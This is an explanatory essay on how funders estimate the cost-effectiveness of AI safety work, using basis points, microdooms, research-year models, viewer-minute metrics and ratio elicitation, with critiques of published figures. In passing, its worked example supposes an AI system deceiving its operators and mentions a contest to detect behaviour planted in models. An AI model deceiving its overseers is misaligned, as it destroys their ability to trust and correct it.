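Existing funders are acting as if more money will come. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's global health work to $1 billion, saying it expects much more funding in future. It has also greatly increased its AI grants, though most of that money did not come from new donors.

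The largest new pools of money may contribute little to reducing catastrophic risk. The foundation that controls OpenAI owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Olson. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the foundation had put Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, in charge of work on "AI resilience" and had hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its health grants.

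Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund would have been worth $75 billion at the listing price and about $50 billion after the shares fell. The company says that much of its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. The only use it has named is work on AI's effect on jobs, to which it had already committed $200 million. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so groups that campaign for limits on AI would still depend on other donors.

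## Estimating risk reduction per dollar

To choose between grants, or between giving now and waiting, funds need to measure how much good a dollar does. For catastrophic AI risk, the most direct measure is how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. Grantmakers express this in basis points or microdooms. A basis point is a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. A microdoom is a reduction of 0.0001 percentage points, or 1 in a million, in the probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. A $60 million programme that lowered existential risk from 10% to 9.98% would remove two basis points, at a cost of $30 million per basis point or $300,000 per microdoom.

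Both units count absolute reductions. A 1% relative cut in a risk removes ten basis points if the risk is 10%, but only one if the risk is 1%. An estimate also has to specify a period, such as the next twenty years or the next century. People who leave out the initial risk or the period can disagree by a factor of ten without noticing.

### From the grant up

A bottom-up estimate multiplies the probabilities of the events that lead from the grant to the avoided catastrophe. For example, a team might want $500,000 to build a tool that detects when an AI system is deceiving its operators.

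| Step | Evaluator's estimate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The team builds a tool that works | 30% | 30% |
| Nobody else would have built it in time | 25% | 7.5% |
| The companies that need it use it | 20% | 1.5% |
| Undetected deception would otherwise lead to catastrophe | 5% | 0.075% |
| The tool prevents that catastrophe | 1% | 0.00075% |

The final figure is 7.5 microdooms, so the grant costs about $67,000 per microdoom, or $6.7 million per basis point. If the evaluator was too optimistic by a factor of two at every step, the true cost is 32 times as high, or $213 million per basis point. But some errors will probably cancel. If each estimate is likely to be within a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is likely to be within a factor of about five.

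The chain leaves out anything the evaluator didn't think of. The tool might fail, but building it might train three good researchers, making the grant better than estimated. The tool might also reassure a company into releasing a system it should have held back. Accounting for possible harm can greatly lower the estimate. A project with a 55% chance of lowering risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount does only a tenth as much good, on average, as one certain to lower risk by that amount.

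Nuño Sempere discusses this method in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote for the charity evaluator SoGive and published some years later. He warns that an evaluator who takes the method far enough ends up with numbers that convince nobody else, and perhaps not the evaluator either. When the method is used to evaluate a single researcher, the last probabilities in the chain are too small to judge by intuition.

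### From the field down

Sempere prefers a top-down estimate, in which the evaluator guesses how much the whole field of AI safety reduces risk, then divides that among its members. This is because it is easier to have an opinion about whether thousands of people lower the risk by 1% or 10% than about whether one person lowers it by ten microdooms.

The simplest version is a straight line. If expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would avert 10 percentage points of risk, each additional person averts about 10 microdooms. At an assumed cost of $1.5 million per career, that is $14.5 million per basis point. But early recruits probably take the most valuable work, so a more realistic model has diminishing returns. One common choice is a logarithm:

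```
Risk averted by a field of N people = 0.2 × ln(N) / ln(100,000)

Risk averted by one more person     ≈ 0.2 / (N × 11.5)
```

In this estimate, the ideal size of the field is 100,000 people, and a field that size would avert 20 percentage points of risk. Each doubling of the field averts another 1.2 percentage points, so each additional person averts less risk than the one before.

| People already in the field | Microdooms averted by the next person | Cost per basis point at $1.5M per career |
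|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49.6 | $3.0M |
| 1,000 | 17 | $8.6M |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | $86M |

The 20% is an assumption that nobody has measured. The estimated risk reduction is proportional to it, so at 2% every cost in the table would be ten times higher. The ideal size has much less effect. Changing it from 100,000 people to a million lowers the first row only from about 50 microdooms to 41.

A less obvious assumption is where the logarithm starts. The formula gives zero for a field of one person, which implies that the second person averts 1.2 percentage points of risk, or 12,000 microdooms. It also implies that a field of 350 people has already averted 10.2 points, about half of the maximum. If the 20 points instead describe what growth from 350 to 100,000 people would add, the next person averts 101 microdooms and a basis point costs $1.5 million. Changing the starting point alone doubles the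 estimated risk reduction per dollar.

Dividing the field's total effect by its size also gives the average member's contribution, not the next recruit's. In the logarithmic model, the average member of the 350 has averted about 290 microdooms, almost six times what the next recruit would avert. Averages hide differences between people. If a tenth of the field does nine-tenths of the good, the median member achieves about a tenth of the average. An evaluator who uses a top-down figure for a fellowship programme therefore needs to know whether the programme produces typical members or exceptional ones.

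In these models, the cost of averting a basis point of risk rises in proportion to the field's annual spending, so estimates made when the field was smaller understate the current cost. For example, if each doubling of annual spending averts one percentage point of risk, averting the next basis point costs about $7 million when the field spends $1 billion a year and $28 million when it spends $4 billion.

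### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Published dollar figures for reducing risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) range from under $2 million to more than $70 billion. Much of the spread exists because the figures are answers to different questions, of which Sempere distinguishes three.

The first estimate is the value of the lives saved. With 8 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 800,000 lives in expectation. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, which makes the reduction worth $8 trillion. The second is the cost of saving the same number of lives elsewhere. The best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, so by this standard the reduction is worth funding at any cost under $4 billion. The third is the lowest price at which a donor can actually buy the reduction.

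Sempere compares paying for risk reduction to buying headphones. Good headphones are worth at least $6,000 to him, but he would be foolish to pay that much because excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a project that costs $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction may be four times as cost-effective as mosquito nets, counting only people alive today, and still be a bad choice for a donor who could buy the same reduction for $30 million. A donor choosing between AI safety and global health needs the comparison with mosquito nets, while one choosing among AI safety projects needs to know what the same reduction costs elsewhere.

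Sempere collected several earlier figures and added three of his own:

| Source | Cost per basis point | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's earlier answer | More than $70B | A price worth paying, judged by what it costs to save lives today |
| Open Philanthropy, as reported by Ajeya Cotra | $20B | A price at which reducing risk would beat global health giving |
| Khorton, an Effective Altruism Forum user | $3.5B | The value of saving people now alive |
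| Linchuan Zhang, 2021 | $100M to $1B | A gut feeling about which grants funders should accept |
| Sempere's upper bound | $3B (range $400M to $23B) | Reject anything that costs more |
| Sempere's lower bound | $5.4M (range $1.5M to $13.2M) | Fund anything cheaper with enthusiasm |
| Sempere's estimate for the AI safety community | $1.8M to $1.25B | What money spent on the field has bought |

Only the last row estimates how much risk reduction money buys. The other rows are prices at which someone would buy risk reduction or refuse to. This distinction can change the result greatly. Sempere's lower bound is about 13,000 times smaller than his earlier answer, mainly because he was answering a different question.

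Open Philanthropy's figure comes from valuing a saved world at $200 trillion. Cotra, who then worked there, mentioned it when discussing research on faster responses to new diseases, and said the organisation had aimed to be conservative. It was not a budget for AI safety. Zhang, the Long-Term Future Fund manager, was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point, leaned towards $300 million for urgent grants and leaned against $1 billion. He reached the $100 million partly by working backwards from a project that funders had recently become willing to support, so it reflects what funders were already doing and can't be used to judge whether they were right. In 2022 he called the numbers off-the-cuff and worried that others would rely on them. Sempere reports that at least one person, Thomas Kwa, derived prices for other projects from Zhang's estimate.

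Sempere's lower bound on what funders should pay to reduce existential risk assumes that those who care about it spend all their money, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, and eliminate the whole risk, which he put at 7% to 30%. They would surely accept that trade, so they should also accept any project that reduces risk at the same cost per percentage point or less. But the bound rises with the money available, and his range is now out of date. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 model of new giving, estimates $6.84 billion a year for AI safety. The estimate depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and the money available jumps in 2028. Five years at that rate would total $34 billion. With Sempere's range for the risk, the lower bound would be between $11 million and $49 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed.

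Sempere's upper bound on the cost of reducing risk comes from a hypothetical project that only humanity as a whole could attempt. It employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and takes the risk from 100% to zero. A proposal that buys less risk reduction per dollar than this project could not solve the problem even if the whole world paid for it. Sempere concedes that the bound doesn't strictly apply to a small donor, but he treats exceeding it as a warning of gross inefficiency.

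The estimate for the AI safety community uses four inputs:

- The community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- It has 300 to 10,000 members.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- Their careers so far have lasted three to seven years on average.

Dividing the cost of all those careers by the risk reduced gives a range whose top is about 700 times its bottom. SoGive's editors suspected that the community was smaller than estimated and had reduced risk by more, both of which would lower the cost per basis point, though they also thought that each person cost more. Sempere counts only the community's positive effects, but he notes that people from the same circles helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the movement's net effect might be negative. His figure is also an average across researchers, and an additional researcher probably costs more per basis point.

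The estimate also depends on which average is used. The median cost in Sempere's simulations is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion. Suppose a $1 million project has an even chance of averting one basis point or a hundredth of one. Its cost per basis point is either $1 million or $100 million, which averages $50.5 million. But the project averts 0.505 basis points on average, which works out to about $2 million per basis point. A donor who wants the greatest expected reduction should average the risk averted per dollar and invert the result. With Sempere's simulations, that gives about $7.4 million per basis point. His lower bound of $5.4 million is a mean and his upper bound of $3 billion is a median, so the two are not quite comparable. The mean of the upper bound is $6.6 billion.

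### A model that compares causes

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model that compares existential risk projects with projects in global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range of plausible values for each input, and the model calculates results for 150,000 random combinations. For each combination, it also randomly picks whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. In the vast majority of cases an existential risk project changes nothing, and in a few it prevents or causes extinction.

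One of its example projects is an $8 billion to $20 billion effort on AI misalignment. A member of the team wrote in the comments that it would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the project would cost $133 million to $333 million per basis point. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* miscalculates this as $1.6 million to $4 million, which would make the project one of the best bargains available. The correct figure is about 83 times higher.

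Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because it is unclear from the comment whether the 0.6% is an absolute reduction in risk. The Rethink Priorities team writes elsewhere that it measures effectiveness as a proportional reduction in yearly risk. If the 0.6% is a share of a 10% risk, the project averts only 6 basis points of risk, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion per basis point.

The developers did not intend these numbers as estimates. They had hoped to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not agree on them, and they advised readers to put very little trust in the ones they released. Critics disagreed about whether the numbers were too high or too low. One thought that a project spending more than $8 billion should have a much higher chance of success than 3%. A developer replied that alignment might be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or easy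 enough to solve without it, and that even a good solution might not be adopted.

The simulations are also unstable when the model counts the distant future. The average value of an existential risk project swings between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 draws to the next, and stabilizes only after billions of draws. A few extreme combinations of inputs account for most of the average. The model draws each input independently, but its developers point out that a correlation between two inputs could reverse the result, for instance if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would have spread quickly through space.

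### What the United States should spend

Governments already put a price on risks to life, and Stanford economist Charles Jones applies their method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a value of $10 million per American life. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He gives no weight to future generations in this argument.

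In Jones's model, people choose how much of their income to spend on reducing a single risk that arrives at the end of a period. In the main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was small or hard to reduce. The 1% risk in the main case is cautious by the standards of the field, since the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%.

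The spending shares in the March 2025 version look too high by Jones's own value of life, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, but it removes only a 0.33% chance of death, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. With all ten years counted, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety in the main case, and the best amount to spend is zero. In the published chapter's abstract, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most scenarios.

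That conclusion may still hold for a different reason. In the main case, spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, removes 25 basis points of risk, at more than $1 trillion each. Even at $1.25 billion, the top of Sempere's range for the AI safety community, a basis point is about 900 times cheaper. Counting only Americans, a basis point is worth 34,000 lives, or $340 billion at Jones's value of a life. If the government could buy even a few for $333 million each, the benefit would be a thousand times the cost. So the case for spending much more than today is strong, but the right share of GDP depends on how quickly the cheap opportunities would run out, which nobody knows. Jones's broader point, which he repeated to Stanford GSB (2026), is that a risk of only 1% justifies large sums.

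*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) converts Jones's range of 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, though the upper figure should be about $2.3 trillion. A commenter objected that charities in poor countries save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life that Jones uses, so the same money would save far more people there. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones is addressing American policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure for other risks. Both are right, but about different questions. Jones shows what the United States would be willing to pay, and philanthropists should not take that as evidence that the spending is cost-effective for them.

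### When the risk stays high

The value of reducing risk by a basis point depends on what would happen after the catastrophe was avoided, so donors who agree on what the reduction costs can still disagree about what it is worth. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is very high should value reducing it less.

His simplest model gives each century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

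```
v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ...]  =  v × (1 − r) / r
```

At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times that of this century, because humanity will probably not last long. At 0.1%, it is 999 times. Lowering the risk in this century alone by an absolute amount d is worth d × v / r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. So a reduction of one basis point is worth 0.0005 of a century at 20% and 0.1 of a century at 0.1%, which is 200 times as much. If the risk stays at 20% forever, extinction is eventually certain, and work that only makes this century safer delays it without lowering its total probability. An estimate in microdooms therefore means little unless it states the period it covers.

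Thorstad tries several assumptions that might strengthen the pessimist's case for reducing risk, but under each one the case is stronger if risk is low. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth is worth 0.5 times the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times that value, but cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times. If value stays constant, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only 0.56 times the value of the present century.

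Thorstad thinks the best defense of the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value is the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. He finds the evidence for it weak. He doesn't claim that reducing existential risk is worthless, only that its value may not be astronomical.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that AI is unusual among risks. If the main danger lies in one transition to systems more capable than people, humanity faces it only once, and a world that handled it well might have better tools against every other danger. Defenders also don't need to be sure that risk will fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century after the transition and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The future beyond the present danger is then worth about 1,000 centuries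 on average, compared with five if risk were certain to stay at 20%, and nearly all of that value comes from the less likely case.

A sceptic in the discussion of the 2023 model replied that extremely low risk for millions of years may be extremely unlikely, and that people are bad at telling a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. The estimate depends on which probability is right. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* calculated the value of reducing risk in 20 scenarios and found it finite in every one. A minuscule chance of the best scenario therefore does not outweigh the rest, though a 10% chance would.

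Funders who compare causes have to decide how much weight to give the distant future. In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a pooled fund that divides donations among other funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its new model estimates what a further dollar would do in each fund, how quickly that effect shrinks as the fund grows, and when the benefits would arrive. The model sorts the benefits into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. The staff confirmed to a reader that almost any weight above zero on the last period gives the funds for catastrophic risks a very large score. To keep that weight from deciding the result, they combine the recommendations of 14 worldviews, some of which ignore the distant future.

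Thorstad's argument mostly doesn't affect how a donor who has already chosen AI safety should compare projects, because the value of the future multiplies the value of every project's basis points equally. The exception is a project that would also change the risk in later centuries. The argument doesn't matter at all to a donor who counts only people now alive. At $333 million per basis point, the Rethink Priorities example saves a present life for about $420 in expectation, roughly a twelfth of what the best global health charities need. If the 0.6% was a relative reduction in a 10% risk, the cost is between $1,700 and $4,200 per life, and a single optimistic guess could account for the remaining advantage.

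## Comparing projects without estimating risk directly

The last guesses in a basis-point estimate are the hardest to support, so many evaluators stop before making them. They count something a project produces, such as trained researchers, or ask only whether one project is better than another, which doesn't require knowing how much risk either removes. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates ten possible methods and gives a clear yes to only two: estimating such intermediate outputs, and running sanity checks, such as whether an organisation is doing anything at all.

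### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and tries to draw more people into the field, commissioned the most detailed model of an intermediate output. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems cope with inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less than one QARY:

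```
QARYs per participant = job weight × ability × the sum over 60 years of
    [ labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI ]

Cost-effectiveness = (QARYs with the programme − QARYs without it) / cost in $ millions
```

The job weight is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. The time discount makes research 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, on the theory that early work in a young field attracts others to it.

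In the Center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists of average ability and gives each a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of on something irrelevant to safety. Ignoring discounts, this produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per person, or 60 in total. The total would be zero without the programme, so all 60 are due to it, which is 600 QARYs per $1 million.

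The Center then put its own guesses about costs, participants and careers into the full model:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
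| Trojan Detection Challenge, a research prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: an exceptional scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| For comparison: an exceptional PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

By these figures, a party was about 170 times as cost-effective as a year of an exceptional scientist's work. The party cost about $15 a head, which implies roughly 350 guests, and the Center counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. It assumed that attending raised the average relevance of a guest's later research by about 0.05, as would happen if one guest in 200 switched from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The estimate of 150 QARYs therefore depends on whether one or two people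 changed direction, which nobody checked. The Center notes that parties are much harder to scale up than workshops or prizes.

The Center got its relevance figures by asking practitioners what participants worked on and how the programme might have changed that. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find hidden behaviour planted in AI models, it assumed that average relevance rose from 5.05 to 5.15. Nobody can judge relevance that finely, and halving the increase would roughly halve the programme's long-term value. The Center says in a footnote that asking practitioners is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

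Readers had similar doubts about ability. The comparison scientist scores 84 because the Center assumed ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 before discounts. One reader found the ability settings at one in the published code and asked where the factor of ten came from. Another asked which inputs were the Center's opinions and which were based on evidence such as participant surveys.

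The comparison between students and professionals depends heavily on the time discount, because a student may need eight years to become a researcher. At the Center's 20% annual discount, six research years done eight years from now are worth one done today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would value just 0.23 future research years as much as one today. The two views differ by a factor of about 26. The model can't be used to determine which is right, but it lets people see that they disagree about the discount rate, which is more useful than arguing about whether student groups are "promising".

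The unit also gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a programme that trained civil servants would score zero. The Center suggested setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but doesn't seem to have published one or a revised model. Later evaluators have used simpler units.

### Trained researchers as a currency

Scott Alexander's *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024) used one extra researcher graduating from a programme like MATS as its unit. He asked readers of his blog who had experience in AI alignment to value other things in that unit, and kept 50 of the 61 responses. The median respondent thought giving $1 million to a good grantmaker was worth eight extra researchers, or $125,000 each.

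The answers also imply that improving American AI policy by five percentage points is worth about $8.1 million, or 32.5 good video explainers. Commenters disagreed about this value, so using a common unit had not settled how much policy matters compared with research. One thought it was far too low, because the government can bind every leading American lab. Another replied that the best AI think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million and seem influential, so $8 million might buy such an improvement. A third thought "5%" was too vague for the answers to mean much.

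A commenter pointed out that one more place at MATS costs only a fifth to a quarter of Alexander's rounded figure of $100,000 per researcher, which makes MATS look very cost-effective. But the survey valued a typical graduate, and the next person admitted is probably weaker. Others have often paid for months of that person's earlier training too. The commenter replied that mentors choose fellows by different criteria, so an extra place may bring in a mentor who wants someone other mentors overlooked.

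A fellowship could test whether it changes people's careers by comparing applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests. A cohort of 100 might have only ten people close enough to the cutoff on each side, so the comparison would need several cohorts. It would still be much better than counting graduates, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, once took 133 participants with two organisers, which makes it very cheap per participant but doesn't show how many of their careers it changed.

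### Minutes of attention

Videos are easier to measure because platforms count the viewers. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how many quality-adjusted viewer-minutes channels about AI safety produced per dollar:

```
Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes =
    views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment
```

"Audience" is 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher for people with more influence. Robert Miles's viewers got 12, partly because three people said his videos led them to work in AI safety. "Fidelity" is how well a minute conveys an important message compared with a minute of Miles's average video. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Costs include the creators' time, even if unpaid.

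Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar spent paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes, before any adjustment for quality. A dollar of YouTube advertising would buy about 8, and a dollar of Super Bowl advertising about 24, after tripling to account for the richer audience. The advertising figures leave out the cost of making the video.

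Creators soon challenged the data. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, thought his score should be 389 instead of 18, because Abramovitch had undercounted his viewing time roughly tenfold and counted the cost of more than the four weeks he had spent on his grant. Abramovitch insisted on counting all 13 weeks, at $2,000 each. Combining Trazzi's viewing time with Abramovitch's cost gives a score of about 120, so their disagreement about cost alone changes the score about threefold. Miles calculated that the estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, partly because it left out the popular videos he made for another channel, Computerphile. Chen replied that the cost included years when Miles had paid for his own work.

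The quality weights made even more difference. Trazzi rated his own YouTube channel at 2.7, while Abramovitch had given it 0.2. Creators have an interest in high ratings, but the evaluators' weights were also subjective, based mostly on watching the videos and talking to people. Drew Spartz, another creator, suggested using advertising prices, since advertisers pay 10 to 100 times as much for a view of a long video as for a view of a short clip. This would replace opinion with a market price, but that price reflects how well an audience can be sold things, which is not the kind of influence a safety funder wants.

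Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. He ranked Trazzi's TikTok clips first among the channels by views per dollar, with 217, but fifth by the geometric mean of views and minutes. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute clip, and that he would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes.

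Both measures may fail to track what people do afterwards. One channel, Siliconversations, devoted a video to asking viewers to email their representatives, and about 80,000 views produced more than 2,000 emails. A more polished video that Rational Animations made with the campaign group ControlAI had 1.4 million views and apparently led to far fewer emails. The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers, surveys readers instead. On average, 22% of the people exposed to its work lastingly changed their minds about whether AI could threaten human existence. This is closer to what a funder wants to know, although a changed opinion is still several steps from a lower risk. 80,000 Hours, which makes videos as well as giving career advice, thinks an hour of viewing could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.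 With a hundredfold range between two products of the same organisation, minutes are not a useful way to compare a video with a research grant.

The estimates can still help a funder choose between similar channels, but they describe what established channels achieved on average. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for paying twenty people to make videos for three months. New creators will probably do worse, because the channels an evaluator can find are mostly ones that succeeded.

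A newer approach predicts a specific result for each grant. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, from 2026, estimates how much a grant would add to what would happen anyway. According to its forecast for one Foresight Institute programme, a cohort is already funded and will produce work regardless of the grant. Unlike a QARY estimate, such a forecast can be publicly shown to be wrong, but the predicted result must still be worth achieving.

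### Comparing a grant with a breakeven grant

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund rarely calculated this much. One guessed that they wrote out an explicit estimate for 5% to 20% of grants. Another more often compared an application with a "breakeven" grant, one that is only just worth funding. If a breakeven grant costs $40,000 and an applicant wants $120,000, the manager asks whether the world would be better with this project or with three breakeven grants. If the applicant wants $100,000, the manager asks whether two projects like this one would be better than five breakeven grants.

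A fund manager can ask whether a project is better than what the same money would otherwise fund, such as three researchers' salaries. This question accounts for the project's cost and the funding bar without an estimate of risk. It is also easier to answer honestly than "Is this a good project?", because most projects sound good when considered alone. But it works best for similar projects. A manager who has seen fifty research stipends can say whether a new one is better than usual, while comparing a stipend with a campaign for a new law requires a view on how much laws matter.

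The comparison also depends on a reference grant that changes with the fund's income. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rejects the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark partly for this reason and partly because the fund's successes varied so much from year to year. It suggests using a programme such as MATS instead, much as GiveWell has compared charities with giving cash to poor people. A funder could reject any proposal that seemed worse than paying for more places at MATS. This benchmark would stay useful only while extra places remained about as good as earlier ones.

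### Asking for ratios

If a manager can say that a project beats three breakeven grants, they can perhaps also say how many it would take to match it. Relative value elicitation asks people many such questions and fits a common scale to the answers. Suppose an evaluator gives three ratios:

- Project A is 5 times as valuable as project B.
- Project B is 4 times as valuable as project C.
- Project A is 8 times as valuable as project C.

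The first two answers imply that A is worth 20 times as much as C, which contradicts the third. If A costs ten times as much as C, the evaluator should fund A based on the first two answers but C based on the third. An evaluator who had given each project only one number would not have noticed the contradiction.

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, resolves such conflicts with a geometric mean. He sets C at 1, so A becomes √(20 × 8), or about 12.6, and B stays at 4. A method that spread the error evenly over all three answers would put A at 10.9 and B at 2.9. The fitted scale looks precise either way, but the ratio of A to B is 3.2 with the first method and 3.7 with the second, and the evaluator originally put it at 5.

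Real answers were less consistent. Six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing the value of 15 pieces of research, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. One researcher's answers made one item 400 times as valuable as another when linked through a chain of comparisons, but only 33 times as valuable when the two were compared directly. The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the items but not on how much their values differed. For one researcher, the best item was about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, and for another it was several trillion times. Linchuan Zhang rated one of his own posts much higher than the others did, and another lower.

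Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried again with nine real grants and let participants give ranges. Participants compared pairs of grants. Separately, they compared each grant with a reference grant, then compared the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. One person's two ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. After an hour's discussion the participants mostly agreed, though they may have been following each other. The exercise took about three to five hours of everyone's combined time per grant, and Sempere thought practice might reduce that to one.

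Sempere compared the results with a quick direct estimate for the Oxford group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. He assumed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would appear in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then build it. He guessed that the group raised the chance of this going well from 50% to 55%. These inputs give 16 basis points, though Sempere reports 8.1, apparently because he also multiplied by the 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got 52 basis points. The direct method was therefore no more stable than the ratios, but critics could see which guess to dispute. Sempere concluded that ratios suit small decisions, and that a model of how a project reduces risk is worth the extra time for large ones.

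The ratio between two projects' values may also stay the same when an evaluator changes their mind about how much the future is worth, and it can be more precise than the estimate of either value. The forum post *Relative value functions* gives the example of two similar conferences. An evaluator may be fairly sure that one is slightly better but have little idea how either compares with a forum post. Converting both conferences into a distant unit, such as years of progress, loses the evaluator's more precise comparison between them. *Relative value functions* proposes a grid that gives a range for the ratio between every pair of items, so that any item can serve as the unit of value.

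### Scoring rubrics

A rubric requires less of the evaluator, who scores every project on the same criteria, perhaps from 1 to 10, and adds up the points. This is quick, treats applicants alike and lets rejected applicants see where they lost points, so it appeals to funders who have to explain their decisions.

Adding the points is misleading when some projects are ten or more times as valuable as others. Suppose two projects each score 5 for feasibility and 5 for the team, but one addresses a problem 100 times as important and scores 10 for importance while the other scores 5. The totals are 20 and 15, so a project that is 100 times as valuable scores only a third higher. If the weaker project costs half as much, it gets more points per dollar, although the stronger one does 50 times as much good per dollar. Adding can also hide a fatal flaw, since a superb team with a feasible plan to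 do something useless could score 20 out of 30. The Alignment Project avoids this by requiring proposals to pass every criterion, but a pass mark does not distinguish good proposals from extraordinary ones.

The framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness, which many donors use to choose between causes, has the same weakness if people add up scores for the three. Its factors are meant to be multiplied:

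```
Good per extra dollar =
      good done per 1% of the problem solved              (importance)
    × % of the problem solved per 1% more resources       (tractability)
    × % more resources per extra dollar                   (neglectedness)
```

Suppose solving 1% of a problem does 10,000 units of good, and 1% more resources would solve 0.1% of it. If the field spends $100 million a year, another $1 million is 1% more and does 1,000 units of good. If the field spends $10 million, the same gift is 10% more and does 10,000 units of good. A donor who scored neglectedness as 6 in the first case and 8 in the second, then added those scores to the scores for other factors, would miss most of that difference. Adding scores is correct only if each point stands for a fixed multiple, such as three times as much.

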